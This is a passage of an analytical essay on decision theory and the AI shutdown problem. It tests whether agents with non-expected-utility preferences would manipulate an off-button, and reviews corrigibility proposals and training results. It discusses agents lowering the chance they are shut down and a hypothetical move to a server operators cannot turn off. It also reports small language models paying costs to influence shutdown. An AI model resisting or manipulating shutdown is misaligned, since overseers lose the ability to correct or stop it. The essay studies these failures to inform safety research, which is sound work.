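For the other direction, suppose an agent satisfies betweenness and prefers X to Y. Let A be pX + (1 − p)Y and B be qX + (1 − q)Y, with p larger than q. The agent prefers A to Y, because A is either X or a mixture of X and Y. B is either Y or a mixture of A and Y in which A's share is q/p. (If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, for example, B is half A and half Y.) So the agent prefers A to B, again by betweenness.

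We also need to show that an agent that prefers A to B must prefer X to Y. If it preferred Y to X, then by the previous argument, with X and Y swapped, it would prefer B to A. If it were indifferent between X and Y, then A and B would both be as good as X by betweenness, so by Transitivity it would be indifferent between A and B. Both cases contradict its preference for A over B, so by Completeness it must prefer X to Y.

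Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, with each outcome at a corner and each mixture of two lotteries on the straight line between them. For an expected utility maximizer, each set of equally good lotteries lies on a straight line, and these lines are parallel. Lin (2026) explains in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that betweenness keeps the lines straight but allows them to have different slopes. This is enough to permit the Allais choices.

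Readers can easily overlook how much Independence adds to this. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that two conditions, which together roughly amount to betweenness, were enough to derive expected utility. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reports that Paul Samuelson convinced Savage by letter in 1950 that the conditions were not enough.

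### Independence inside the indifference-shift condition

On one reading, the indifference-shift condition supplies what is missing. Thornley requires the agent to be indifferent between lotteries that differ only by a shift of probability between "indifferent sublotteries". A sublottery consists of some of the trajectories in a lottery, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. It can itself be a gamble. For example, if a lottery gives three trajectories probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the first two form a sublottery with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

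Read broadly, the condition lets us exchange any two lotteries that the agent finds equally good, wherever they occur inside a larger lottery. An agent indifferent between X and Y must then be indifferent between 0.5X + 0.5Z and 0.5Y + 0.5Z for every Z. (This exchange moves all of X's probability to Y, which the condition has to allow because Thornley's proof makes such complete replacements.) This requirement is Independence for the case of indifference, which Fishburn and Wakker treat as one version of the axiom.

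They also show that Independence has been assumed without being stated before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it. Their theory mixes whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of individual ones, which makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. The mathematician Norman Dalkey noticed this assumption in 1949, but few people read his paper. The economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Independence first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash, as a rule about replacing one lottery with an equally good one.

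The broad reading, combined with Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, leads quickly to expected utility. Suppose there is a best trajectory and a worst one, as there must be if there are finitely many trajectories, and the agent prefers the best to the worst.

1. By Continuity, each trajectory t is exactly as good as some mixture of the best and the worst. Let u(t) be the share of the best in that mixture.
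2. By the broad reading, we can replace each trajectory in a lottery with its equivalent mixture, and the result is as good as the original.
3. Only the best and the worst trajectories now remain, and the total probability of the best is the expected value of u.
4. By Better Chances, the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best trajectory the higher probability, so it maximizes the expected value of u.

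In the running example, an expected utility maximizer finds shutdown, worth 1, as good as a 20 percent chance of success, worth 5, and otherwise 0. Prevent gives shutdown with probability 0.4 and success with probability 0.3, so it is as good as a 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 38 percent chance of success. Leave is equivalent to a 32 percent chance and Cause to a 23 percent chance. Multiplying these chances by 5 gives the earlier values of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.15.

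Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, presents a stronger result that the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published in 1953. Besides Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, they need only that the agent stays indifferent between two equally good lotteries when each is mixed half and half with the same third lottery. Their version of Continuity says that if a mixture of X and Y is at least as good as Z at each of a sequence of shares, and those shares approach a limit, then the mixture at the limit is also at least as good as Z. For an agent that meets Better Chances, this follows from the version used so far. Mixtures of X and Y get steadily better as the share of the preferred lottery grows, so if they become at least as good as Z at some share between 0 and 1, the mixture at that share is exactly as good as Z.

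Their theorem does not assume Better Chances, because Better Chances follows from the other conditions. The indifference-shift condition, which seems merely technical, therefore restricts the agent more than the condition that Thornley defends as minimally sensible. If we read the indifference-shift condition broadly, an agent that meets all the conditions of the First Theorem but does not maximize expected utility must either have preferential gaps or violate Continuity. The earlier agent that scores facts discovered and users helped on separate scales has such gaps.

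### Lexicographic agents

Lexicographic agents are an example of the second possibility. Such an agent with two utility functions prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected value on the first, or when they tie on the first and X has the higher expected value on the second. For example, the first function could be minus the number of people harmed, and the second could be the value of the agent's project, as in the running example.

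This agent scores each lottery with two functions, ranking lotteries by the first score and using the second only to break ties, so its preferences are complete and transitive. The scores do not depend on which other options are available, so it also satisfies Option Set Independence. It can meet Backward Induction by planning one step ahead, and it meets Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation as long as neither function depends on whether the agent tried to manipulate the button.

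It satisfies Better Chances because moving from a share q of X to a larger share p changes each expected value by p − q times the difference between X and Y. Since p − q is positive, each difference keeps its sign and ties remain ties, so the function that decides between X and Y also decides between the two mixtures, in the same direction. It also satisfies the indifference-shift condition on the broad reading, because it is indifferent between two lotteries only if they tie on both functions, and moving probability between them then leaves both expected values unchanged.

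Continuity fails when the options are a project worth 5 that harms no one, a project worth 4 that harms no one, and an outcome in which someone is harmed. A mixture of the first and third is worse than the second if it involves any chance of harm, however small, and better if it involves none, so no mixture is exactly as good as the second. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) show in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that preferences that violate Herstein and Milnor's version of Continuity cannot be represented even by a set of ordinary utility functions, though such a set can represent the preferences of the agent with two separate scales.

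Giving up Continuity does not make the lexicographic agent leave the button alone, and its behavior there still fits the First Theorem. If neither staying on nor shutting down could harm anyone, the two outcomes tie on the first function, so the second determines the choice and the agent chooses Prevent. If staying on carries a one-in-a-million chance of harm and shutdown carries none, the agent prefers P to U and chooses Cause, even if the project could be worth 5 million instead of 5. Exact ties in expected harm will be rare in practice, so the first function would nearly always determine the choice. An agent whose first function counts interference itself would behave differently, but it would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

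### What the proof actually uses

Thornley proves the First Theorem by replacing trajectories with twins that differ from them only in what the agent tried to do to the button, and by applying Better Chances to U and P. He never replaces a trajectory with an equally good gamble, which is the step that produced expected utility above. At one point he exchanges the versions of P and U as whole lotteries, but we get the same result by exchanging their trajectories one by one.

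We can therefore replace the indifference-shift condition with the much weaker swap condition. Under this condition, if we replace trajectories in a lottery with others that the agent finds equally good, one for one and at the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. The swap condition holds for any rule that depends only on how good and how likely each trajectory is. It also holds for any rule that meets Dekel's axioms, because one of them, monotonicity, makes equally good outcomes interchangeable.

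This gives a weakened First Theorem for betweenness rules. Take an agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Backward Induction, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, Transitivity, the swap condition and betweenness. In a shutdown-influencing state:

- it chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P;
- it chooses Cause if it prefers P to U;
- it is indifferent among the three actions if it is indifferent between U and P.

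The proof uses the swap condition to rewrite all three actions with the trajectories of Leave. Prevent is exactly as good as fP + (1 − f)U, and Cause is exactly as good as hP + (1 − h)U, for the same P and U as in Leave. If the agent prefers U to P, betweenness implies that it prefers mixtures with more U, as shown above, so Prevent is best because it has the most U. If the agent prefers P to U, Cause is best because it has the most P. If the agent is indifferent between P and U, every mixture is exactly as good as P, so by Transitivity the three actions are equally good.

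One can also quickly see that such an agent never has a reason to choose Leave over both alternatives, because Leave is a mixture of the other two. In the running example, a 60 percent chance of taking Prevent and a 40 percent chance of taking Cause gives a press probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6, the same as Leave. Betweenness places a mixture between its parts, so Leave can tie for best but never be the only best action. An agent that meets the other conditions must therefore violate betweenness to strictly prefer leaving the button alone.

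### Weighted utility

Chew's weighted utility rule, from 1983, is the standard example of a betweenness rule that violates Independence. Each outcome x has a utility u(x) and a positive weight w(x). If a lottery gives x the probability p(x), its value is

V = (sum of p(x) × w(x) × u(x)) ÷ (sum of p(x) × w(x)).

If all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave expected utility. If bad outcomes have larger weights, the agent is more cautious.

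To see that the rule satisfies betweenness, let W(X) be the average weight in lottery X. The value of the mixture aX + (1 − a)Y is then

(a × W(X) × V(X) + (1 − a) × W(Y) × V(Y)) ÷ (a × W(X) + (1 − a) × W(Y)).

This is an ordinary weighted average of V(X) and V(Y), so it lies between them, and it moves toward V(X) as a grows.

The rule permits the Allais choices. Suppose that winning nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 85 and 100, and that winning nothing has a weight of 3 while the other two outcomes have a weight of 1. The certain million is worth 85, and the gamble is worth (0.1 × 100 + 0.89 × 85) ÷ (0.01 × 3 + 0.99), or about 84.0. In the second choice, the chance of one million is worth about 3.36 and the chance of five million about 3.57. The agent therefore takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second, as most people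 do.

In the running example, suppose the values 0, 1 and 5 have weights 3, 2 and 1. Staying on is worth (0.5 × 1 × 5) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25, half of what it is worth to an expected utility maximizer. Shutdown is still worth 1. If an action has press probability p, the weighted sum of utilities is 2p + 2.5(1 − p) and the sum of weights is 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2, so the action is worth 1.25 − 0.25p. Prevent is worth 1.15, Leave 1.10 and Cause 1.025. The agent still chooses Prevent, even though it is much more cautious than an expected utility maximizer.

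It does so even though it violates the broad reading of the indifference-shift condition. The agent is indifferent between shutdown and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of 5 and a 4/7 chance of 0, because both are worth 1. When each is mixed half and half with a certain 5, the shutdown mixture is worth about 2.33 and the gamble mixture about 2.27, so the agent is no longer indifferent. As Thornley words it, the First Theorem may well not cover this agent, but the weakened version does.

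Making the agent more cautious changes which action it takes but doesn't make it choose Leave. If the weight on failure rises from 3 to 4, staying on is worth exactly 1, and the agent is indifferent among the three actions. With any larger weight, it prefers shutdown and chooses Cause. Soares and colleagues found the same narrow balance by adjusting the reward for shutdown instead of the agent's caution.

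These results need the swap condition, because without it two equally good trajectories could have different weights. Suppose that shutdown has a weight of 6 after the agent chooses Prevent, and 2 otherwise. Shutdown is worth 1 either way when it is certain, so the agent still satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It also satisfies Better Chances. But Prevent is now worth (0.4 × 6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 × 5) ÷ (0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.9 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.08. Leave is still worth 1.10, so the agent leaves the button alone.

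Thornley finds it hard to see how violating the indifference-shift condition could keep an agent from interfering, but this is one way. It also avoids the problem of an aversion that is too weak. If success were worth 50 instead of 5, Prevent would be worth about 4.8 and Leave 5.6, so the agent would still choose Leave. Any weight above 4.5 on shutdown after Prevent is enough to keep the agent from interfering, whatever success is worth.

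The required weight depends on how well the interference works. If Prevent lowered the press probability to 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 27, and if it ruled out a press altogether, no weight on shutdown would help. The larger weight also doesn't stop the agent from choosing Cause when it prefers P to U. And to assign that weight, the agent would still have to recognize every method of manipulating the button, which Thornley doubts that training can ensure.

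### Disappointment aversion

Weighted utility gives each outcome a fixed weight, but in Gul (1991), *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, the weight depends on whether the outcome is worth less than the lottery as a whole. Outcomes that are worth less disappoint the agent, and a single number, β, determines how much more they count. Expected utility is the case where β is 0, and positive values of β produce the Allais choices.

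Because a lottery's value determines which outcomes are disappointing, and those outcomes help to determine the value, the definition is circular. One solves it as an equation. The value v of a lottery is the number at which

the average amount by which outcomes exceed v = (1 + β) × the average amount by which they fall short of it,

where outcomes on the other side of v count as 0 in each average. This is a rearrangement of the formula that Lin gives. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, show how to construct a direct formula from the same ingredients.

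If β = 1, disappointments count double. The value v of staying on in the running example then satisfies 0.5 × (5 − v) = 2 × 0.5 × v, so v is about 1.67. Shutdown is worth 1, which is less, so the agent prefers U to P.

The rule satisfies betweenness. Let a lottery's balance at any number v be the left side of the equation minus the right. The balance falls as v rises and reaches 0 at the lottery's value. For a fixed v, the balance of a mixture is the average of the balances of its parts. If X is worth more than Y, then at the value of X, the balance of X is 0 and that of Y is negative. The balance of a mixture is therefore negative, so the mixture is worth less than X. At the value of Y, the balance of the mixture is positive, so it is worth more than Y. If X and Y have the same value, both balances are 0 there, and so is that of any mixture, which therefore has the same value too. Dekel's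 general theorem describes betweenness rules with an implicit equation of the same kind.

A disappointment-averse agent also satisfies the swap condition, since only the utility of a trajectory enters the equation. The weakened First Theorem therefore applies:

| Rule | Staying on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.50 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.15 | 1 |
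| Weighted utility, weight 3 on failure | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Weighted utility, weight 6 on failure | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Disappointment aversion, β = 1 | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Disappointment aversion, β = 4 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1 |

In every row, the values only rise or only fall from staying on to shutdown, and Leave lies between Prevent and Cause. The disappointment-averse agent switches from Prevent to Cause when β rises above 3, the point at which staying on is worth exactly 1. A press disappoints the agent when β is below that point and relieves it when β is above.

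*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) shows that, when β is positive, the rule's value equals the lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. A pessimistic rule of this form can therefore satisfy betweenness, and an agent whose rule does so interferes with the button as reliably as an expected utility maximizer.

### When one lottery dominates the other

A different weakening of the First Theorem does not assume betweenness and applies to a much wider family of rules, but only in some situations. It relies on stochastic dominance. For each value v, let U(v) be the probability that staying on brings at least v, and let P(v) be the probability that shutting down does. U dominates P if U(v) is at least as high as P(v) for every v and higher for some v.

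A rule strictly respects stochastic dominance if an agent that follows it always prefers a dominating lottery to the one it dominates, whatever other options are available. By the weakened theorem, if an agent follows such a rule, satisfies Backward Induction and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and has a complete and transitive ranking of trajectories, it chooses Prevent if U dominates P and Cause if P dominates U.

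The proof takes one line of algebra. If the press probability is p, an action brings at least v with probability

p × P(v) + (1 − p) × U(v) = U(v) − p × (U(v) − P(v)).

If U dominates P, the difference U(v) − P(v) is never negative and is positive at some level. Lowering p therefore never reduces the chance of reaching any level and raises the chance of reaching at least one. Prevent has the lowest p, so it dominates both Leave and Cause. If P dominates U, the difference has the opposite sign, and Cause dominates the other two. Twin trajectories have the same value, so the argument holds even though the three actions lead to different versions of U and P.

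This version needs neither Better Chances nor the swap condition. It also allows the agent to rank lotteries in cycles, but only where neither lottery dominates the other. But the agent must strictly respect dominance. The fact-finding agent that followed the maximin rule was indifferent among the three actions even though U dominated P.

The two weakened theorems overlap, but neither contains the other. The weighted agent with weights 3, 2 and 1 satisfies betweenness and strictly respects dominance. But if the value 1 has a weight of 10, and the values 0 and 5 have a weight of 1, an even gamble between 5 and 0 is worth 2.5, while an even gamble between 5 and 1 is worth only 15/11, or about 1.36, so the agent prefers the dominated gamble. It still satisfies betweenness, so at the button it acts on its preference between U and P, even if that preference is odd. Lin, like most economists, excludes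 such weights by assumption, and Dekel shows that a betweenness rule respects dominance when the utilities in its implicit equation increase with the value of the outcome.

Dominance is common when an agent's achievements only accumulate. Suppose the fact-finding agent keeps the facts it has found when it shuts down and ranks runs by the number of facts alone. Staying on cannot lower that number, so U dominates P whenever the agent sees some chance of finding another fact. Any agent that strictly respects dominance will then choose Prevent, however cautious it is, because staying on carries no risk of a worse result.

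The running example is different because the project can fail. Staying on gives a 50 percent chance of at least 5, which shutdown cannot give, but shutdown guarantees at least 1, which staying on reaches only half the time, so neither option dominates the other. Most risk-weighted and rank-dependent agents violate betweenness, so neither weakened theorem determines what they do in this example.

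## The case for changing how an agent treats risk

Researchers have proposed making AI systems safer by changing how they treat risk or rank their priorities. In one proposal, the agent still follows expected utility theory but is cautious about resources. In two others, the agent puts obedience or deference ahead of its task. In a fourth, the agent's preferences don't satisfy the Completeness axiom, so that it does not care how long it runs.

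### Caution about resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to have diminishing marginal utility in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar is worth less to the system than the one before. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

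Changing how an agent treats risk is meant to make deals possible with a system that has ended up with the wrong goals. Suppose a system wants only paperclips, can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If it maximizes expected resources, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperating. A system that values each additional unit of resources much less than the one before would settle for very little.

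Forethought recommends the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and a larger α makes the system more cautious. Utility rises with wealth but never reaches 1, and the system treats a given gamble the same way however rich it already is. With α = 0.01, a certain $40 has a utility of 0.33 and a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.32, so the system prefers the certain $40.

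A successful takeover is worth almost exactly 1 to this system, so a 50 percent chance of one is worth 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394, or around 10 cents a day if the system discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

The deal fails if the system thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, because no payment can have a utility above 1. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems might be that confident. It hopes to make deals with weaker ones, which could reveal their goals or do safety research in return for payment. It also warns against making systems too cautious. A system with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.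 If α were instead 10,000 times smaller than in the original example, the necessary payment would rise to about $3.94 million, which humans might still be able to afford for a very capable system.

### Bending the utilities or bending the probabilities

A utility function like Forethought's is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as wealth grows. An agent with a concave utility function still maximizes expected utility, so it meets all four axioms and does not have to give up any of the First Theorem's conditions.

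To see what this means at the button, treat the values 0, 1 and 5 in the running example as amounts of a resource and apply Forethought's function to them:

| α | Staying on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.388 | 0.337 | 0.311 | 0.272 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.551 | 0.578 | 0.619 | 0.632 |

The less cautious agent chooses Prevent and the more cautious one chooses Cause. An agent is indifferent among the three actions only if α is about 0.66, where staying on and shutting down are equally good. Caution about resources changes which lottery the agent prefers, and the agent then acts on that preference, as the First Theorem predicts. If staying on can only add to its wealth, the agent will choose Prevent at any α. This would be true of an agent paid a wage that stops at shutdown, unless interfering with the button put the wage at risk.

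A risk-weighted agent can turn down the same gamble for a different reason. Suppose it values every dollar equally but uses the risk function r(x) = x². It gives an even chance of $100 a weight of one quarter, so it values the gamble at $25 and prefers the certain $40.

The two kinds of caution lead to different preferences when we mix each option half and half with a certain $100. For the concave agent, the mixture with the $40 is worth 0.481 and the mixture with the gamble 0.474, so it still prefers the $40, as Independence requires. For the risk-weighted agent, the mixture with the $40 guarantees $40 and adds a 50 percent chance of $60 more, which the agent counts as a quarter of $60, for a total of $55. The mixture with the gamble gives a 75 percent chance of $100, which the agent counts as 0.5625 × $100 = $56.25, so it now prefers the mixture with the gamble.

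They also differ on takeover. If a risk-weighted agent of this kind values resources in proportion to their amount, it values a 50 percent chance of the universe at a quarter of the universe, so a certain payment would have to be larger than that to deter it from attempting a takeover. If it thought the payment was only 51 percent likely to arrive, the payment would have to exceed 0.25 ÷ 0.2601, or about 96 percent of the universe. Forethought's deals require only small payments because the system's utility has an upper limit, which a small salary almost reaches. Giving less weight to favorable odds does not produce such a limit. Forethought mentions rank-dependent utility theory as another kind of risk aversion but prefers its own function.

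The case for the proposal therefore rests on situations in which the system could rebel, fail and lose its payments. Forethought argues that caution about resources is a broad target that developers can reward accurately, and that it is probably a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. But in a shutdown-influencing state, the agent gives up nothing by interfering and takes on no risk beyond what the probabilities of a button press already include, so a concave utility function gives it no special reason to hold back.

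### Putting obedience first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for giving up Continuity, which is what "non-Archimedean" refers to. In their model of the shutdown problem, a human tells a robot either to shut down or to stay on, and the robot then decides whether to do so and how to carry out its task. They set three requirements:

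- If the human says to shut down, the robot never blocks the shutdown.
- If the human says to stay on, the robot never causes a shutdown.
- The robot's ranking of task actions does not depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of shutting down and staying on does not depend on the task.

Under the last requirement, the robot's utility is the sum of one number for the task and another for shutting down or staying on. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a robot can meet the other two requirements in every task if and only if the second number depends on what the human said. One way to do this is to give the robot a bonus for obeying that is larger than anything it could gain in its task by disobeying. If the value of a task can range from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough.

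Ten tasks can differ by 100 in total value, and no fixed bonus for obeying is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7 and the robot could not tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility whose top layer records whether the robot obeyed and whose second layer records the value of its work. But their proof gives a reason to drop Continuity only if the total value at stake has no limit, because for any limited amount of work a large enough bonus has the same effect within ordinary expected utility theory.

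They recommend building the top layer into the robot and having it learn only the second layer from human choices. If the robot learned both layers from data that left out the humans' commands, it would learn to shut down or stay on, depending on which people had preferred more often, and would disobey a command to do the opposite.

The robot in this model has no influence over what the human says, but in a shutdown-influencing state the agent acts before the humans decide. If an agent with these two layers will obey whatever they decide, it gets full marks on the top layer whether or not they press the button, so Prevent, Leave and Cause all tie. The second layer breaks the tie, and in the running example the agent chooses Prevent. The top layer ensures that the agent shuts down after a press, which the First Theorem already assumes, but it doesn't stop the agent from making a press less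 likely.

Giving obedience strict priority can even make matters worse if obedience can fail by accident. Suppose the agent succeeds in shutting down 99.9 percent of the time when told to, but can always obey an instruction to stay on. Its chance of obeying is then 1 − 0.001p, where p is the probability that the button is pressed. The agent will therefore lower p whenever it can, even if doing so ruins its project. If staying on were less reliable than shutting down, it would choose Cause, even if that ruined its project.

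### Large weights on deference

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent whose values take its own interference into account. In the simplest version of the model, an assistant can disable its off switch and act at once, wait for a human's approval, or turn itself off. It gets separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Waiting scores +1 on deference, and the other two actions each score −1.

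Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. The weights only have to be far enough apart that the assistant never gains by giving up a safety score for its task. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions in the most favorable case. His first theorem shows that an assistant with suitable weights always waits for approval, leaves the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. It does its task as well as it can within those limits.

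This assistant maximizes expected utility, so it meets Continuity and Independence. It violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because it scores lower if it acts without approval than if it waits, gets approval and then does exactly the same thing. The protection also depends on the size of its weights. The assistant loses 14 points on deference by acting without approval, which is enough to deter it when the task utility varies by 2 points but not when it varies by 100. Nayebi avoids this problem by assuming a known limit on the task utility, and notes that designers could scale or clip the utility to fit.

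He also considers an assistant that has learned its scores imperfectly. Its chance of failure in one round is at most a constant C times the total error. The weights above make C equal to 7/3, so a total error of 0.01 keeps the chance of failure below 2.4 percent. The abstract describes the error as a mean square, which is a kind of average, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest difference between the learned and the true utility over every possible history. The assistant must therefore have learned to value deference correctly even where it could use a method of manipulation that never came up in training. The theorem assumes the general aversion that Thornley doubts training can produce.

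Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is also limited to discount factors below 1/9. The discount factor, γ, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task utility. If a is the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, the margin for that score is less than a. The other three safety weights are all larger than a, so M is more than 4a. The condition can therefore hold only if a > 8aγ/(1 − γ), which requires γ < 1/9.

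Such an assistant counts a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of its value. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when agents are more patient, but M grows with the weights, so the limit of 1/9 remains. It's hard to see how an agent this impatient could carry out a long project.

### Strength and scope

The lexicographic proposals seem to draw their protection from what the top layer values, while strict priority only makes that value impossible to outweigh. The running example offers a way to check. Take an agent that dislikes interfering with the button and vary how strongly it does so, what success is worth, and whether it recognizes a particular method of lowering the press probability as interference:

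| Design | Success worth 5 | Success worth 50 | Method the agent does not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 for interfering | Leave | Prevent | Prevent |
| Penalty of 10 for interfering | Leave | Leave | Prevent |
| Strict priority on not interfering | Leave | Leave | Prevent |
| Strict priority on obeying the command | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |

Giving strict priority to not interfering works at any stakes, whereas a penalty of 10 for interfering fails once success is worth more than about 100. Neither helps when the agent finds a method that it doesn't count as interference, because its options then tie on interference and it chooses whichever is best for the project. Giving strict priority to obedience fails in every column because obedience is the wrong thing to value here.

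The claim holds up, but giving one goal strict priority can make an agent too cautious. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. They think the command to shut down largely avoids this problem because it is clear and its consequences are easy to model. That is plausible for obeying the command, but leaving the humans' decision uninfluenced is much harder to define, since almost everything an agent does makes people slightly more or less likely to turn it off. Thornley (2025) observes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. To tell these apart, the agent needs to know a good deal about what people want.

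### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal tries to avoid needing that knowledge by giving up Completeness. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. One example is the earlier fact-finding agent with a preferential gap between every short run and every long one. In this work he defines preference by behavior, so an agent that prefers X to Y reliably chooses X, and an agent with no preference between them chooses at random.

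Thornley responds to the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown at random by arguing that a capable agent never faces a choice between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. If the agent gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, so a capable agent gives every length at least a small probability whatever it does. Its options then differ in how likely each length is and in what it achieves at each length.

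He extends the proposal to lotteries and adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several lotteries will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. He compares this to a customer who gets a free ice cream in a flavor picked by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavors has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Together, these conditions imply what he calls Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another at every possible run length, and better at some length, the agent chooses it, even if the other option makes long runs much more likely.

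Thornley's example is an agent that wants paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown:

| Action | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length, finds that resisting yields one fewer paperclip at both lengths, and allows the shutdown.

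The same reasoning applies to the running example if a press makes the run shorter. Earlier, an expected utility maximizer would give up as much as 0.5 of the value of staying on to choose Prevent. A neutral agent won't give up anything, because Prevent is then no better than Leave after a press and worse without one. But when the agent gives up nothing by interfering, as in a strict shutdown-influencing state, it lacks a preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause, and by Thornley's behavioral definition it may choose any of them.

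Thornley's proof that the agent never resists shutdown assumes that resisting always puts the agent at some disadvantage. Resisting usually takes some time or effort, but it can also bring benefits. If an agent could move to a faster server that its operators cannot turn off, it would get more done however long it ran before shutdown. A neutral agent would therefore move for the extra speed and become harder to shut down as a side effect.

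Critics also worry that traders could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of exchanges, and that the agent would fill in the missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can protect itself without filling them in, by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but that doesn't matter for engineering as long as an agent can be built to do it.

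### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's proposal lets trainers reward neutrality without judging what counts as manipulation. They put an agent through the same environment several times and lower its reward whenever it repeats an earlier run length. They also keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices, so it cannot simply alternate between lengths and does best by choosing at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first tested this method on simple agents in grid worlds. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and still pursued their goals well at each length.

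In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The deep reinforcement learning agents collected coins in the grid worlds described earlier.

The researchers measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks them equally often, about 0.47 if it picks one 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, calculated separately for each length and then averaged. An agent that picks two lengths equally often and collects 3 of 4 possible coins in short runs and all the coins in long ones has a usefulness of 0.875.

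The new agents scored 11 or 18 percent higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm, according to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The language models came close to the maximum. The researchers then gave the language models a kind of choice that they had not trained on, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
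|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to the new setting, but these models still put a probability of 0.23 to 0.30 on giving something up to influence shutdown, which a neutral agent should never do. A model that always took its most likely option would almost never influence shutdown, but one that sampled from its probabilities, as language models usually do, would do so about a quarter of the time. Both models are small by current standards, and the results don't show whether far more capable agents would learn the same behavior.

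Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up what a longer run would bring. The usefulness scores don't resolve this objection because they are calculated separately for each run length, so an agent's score doesn't drop when it picks a short run over a long one that would have brought more coins. Suppose a short run brings at most 1 coin and a long one at most n. An ordinary agent learns to collect n, while a neutral agent that picks each length half the time averages (1 + n)/2. The loss in coins grows without limit as n grows, though with two equally likely lengths it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

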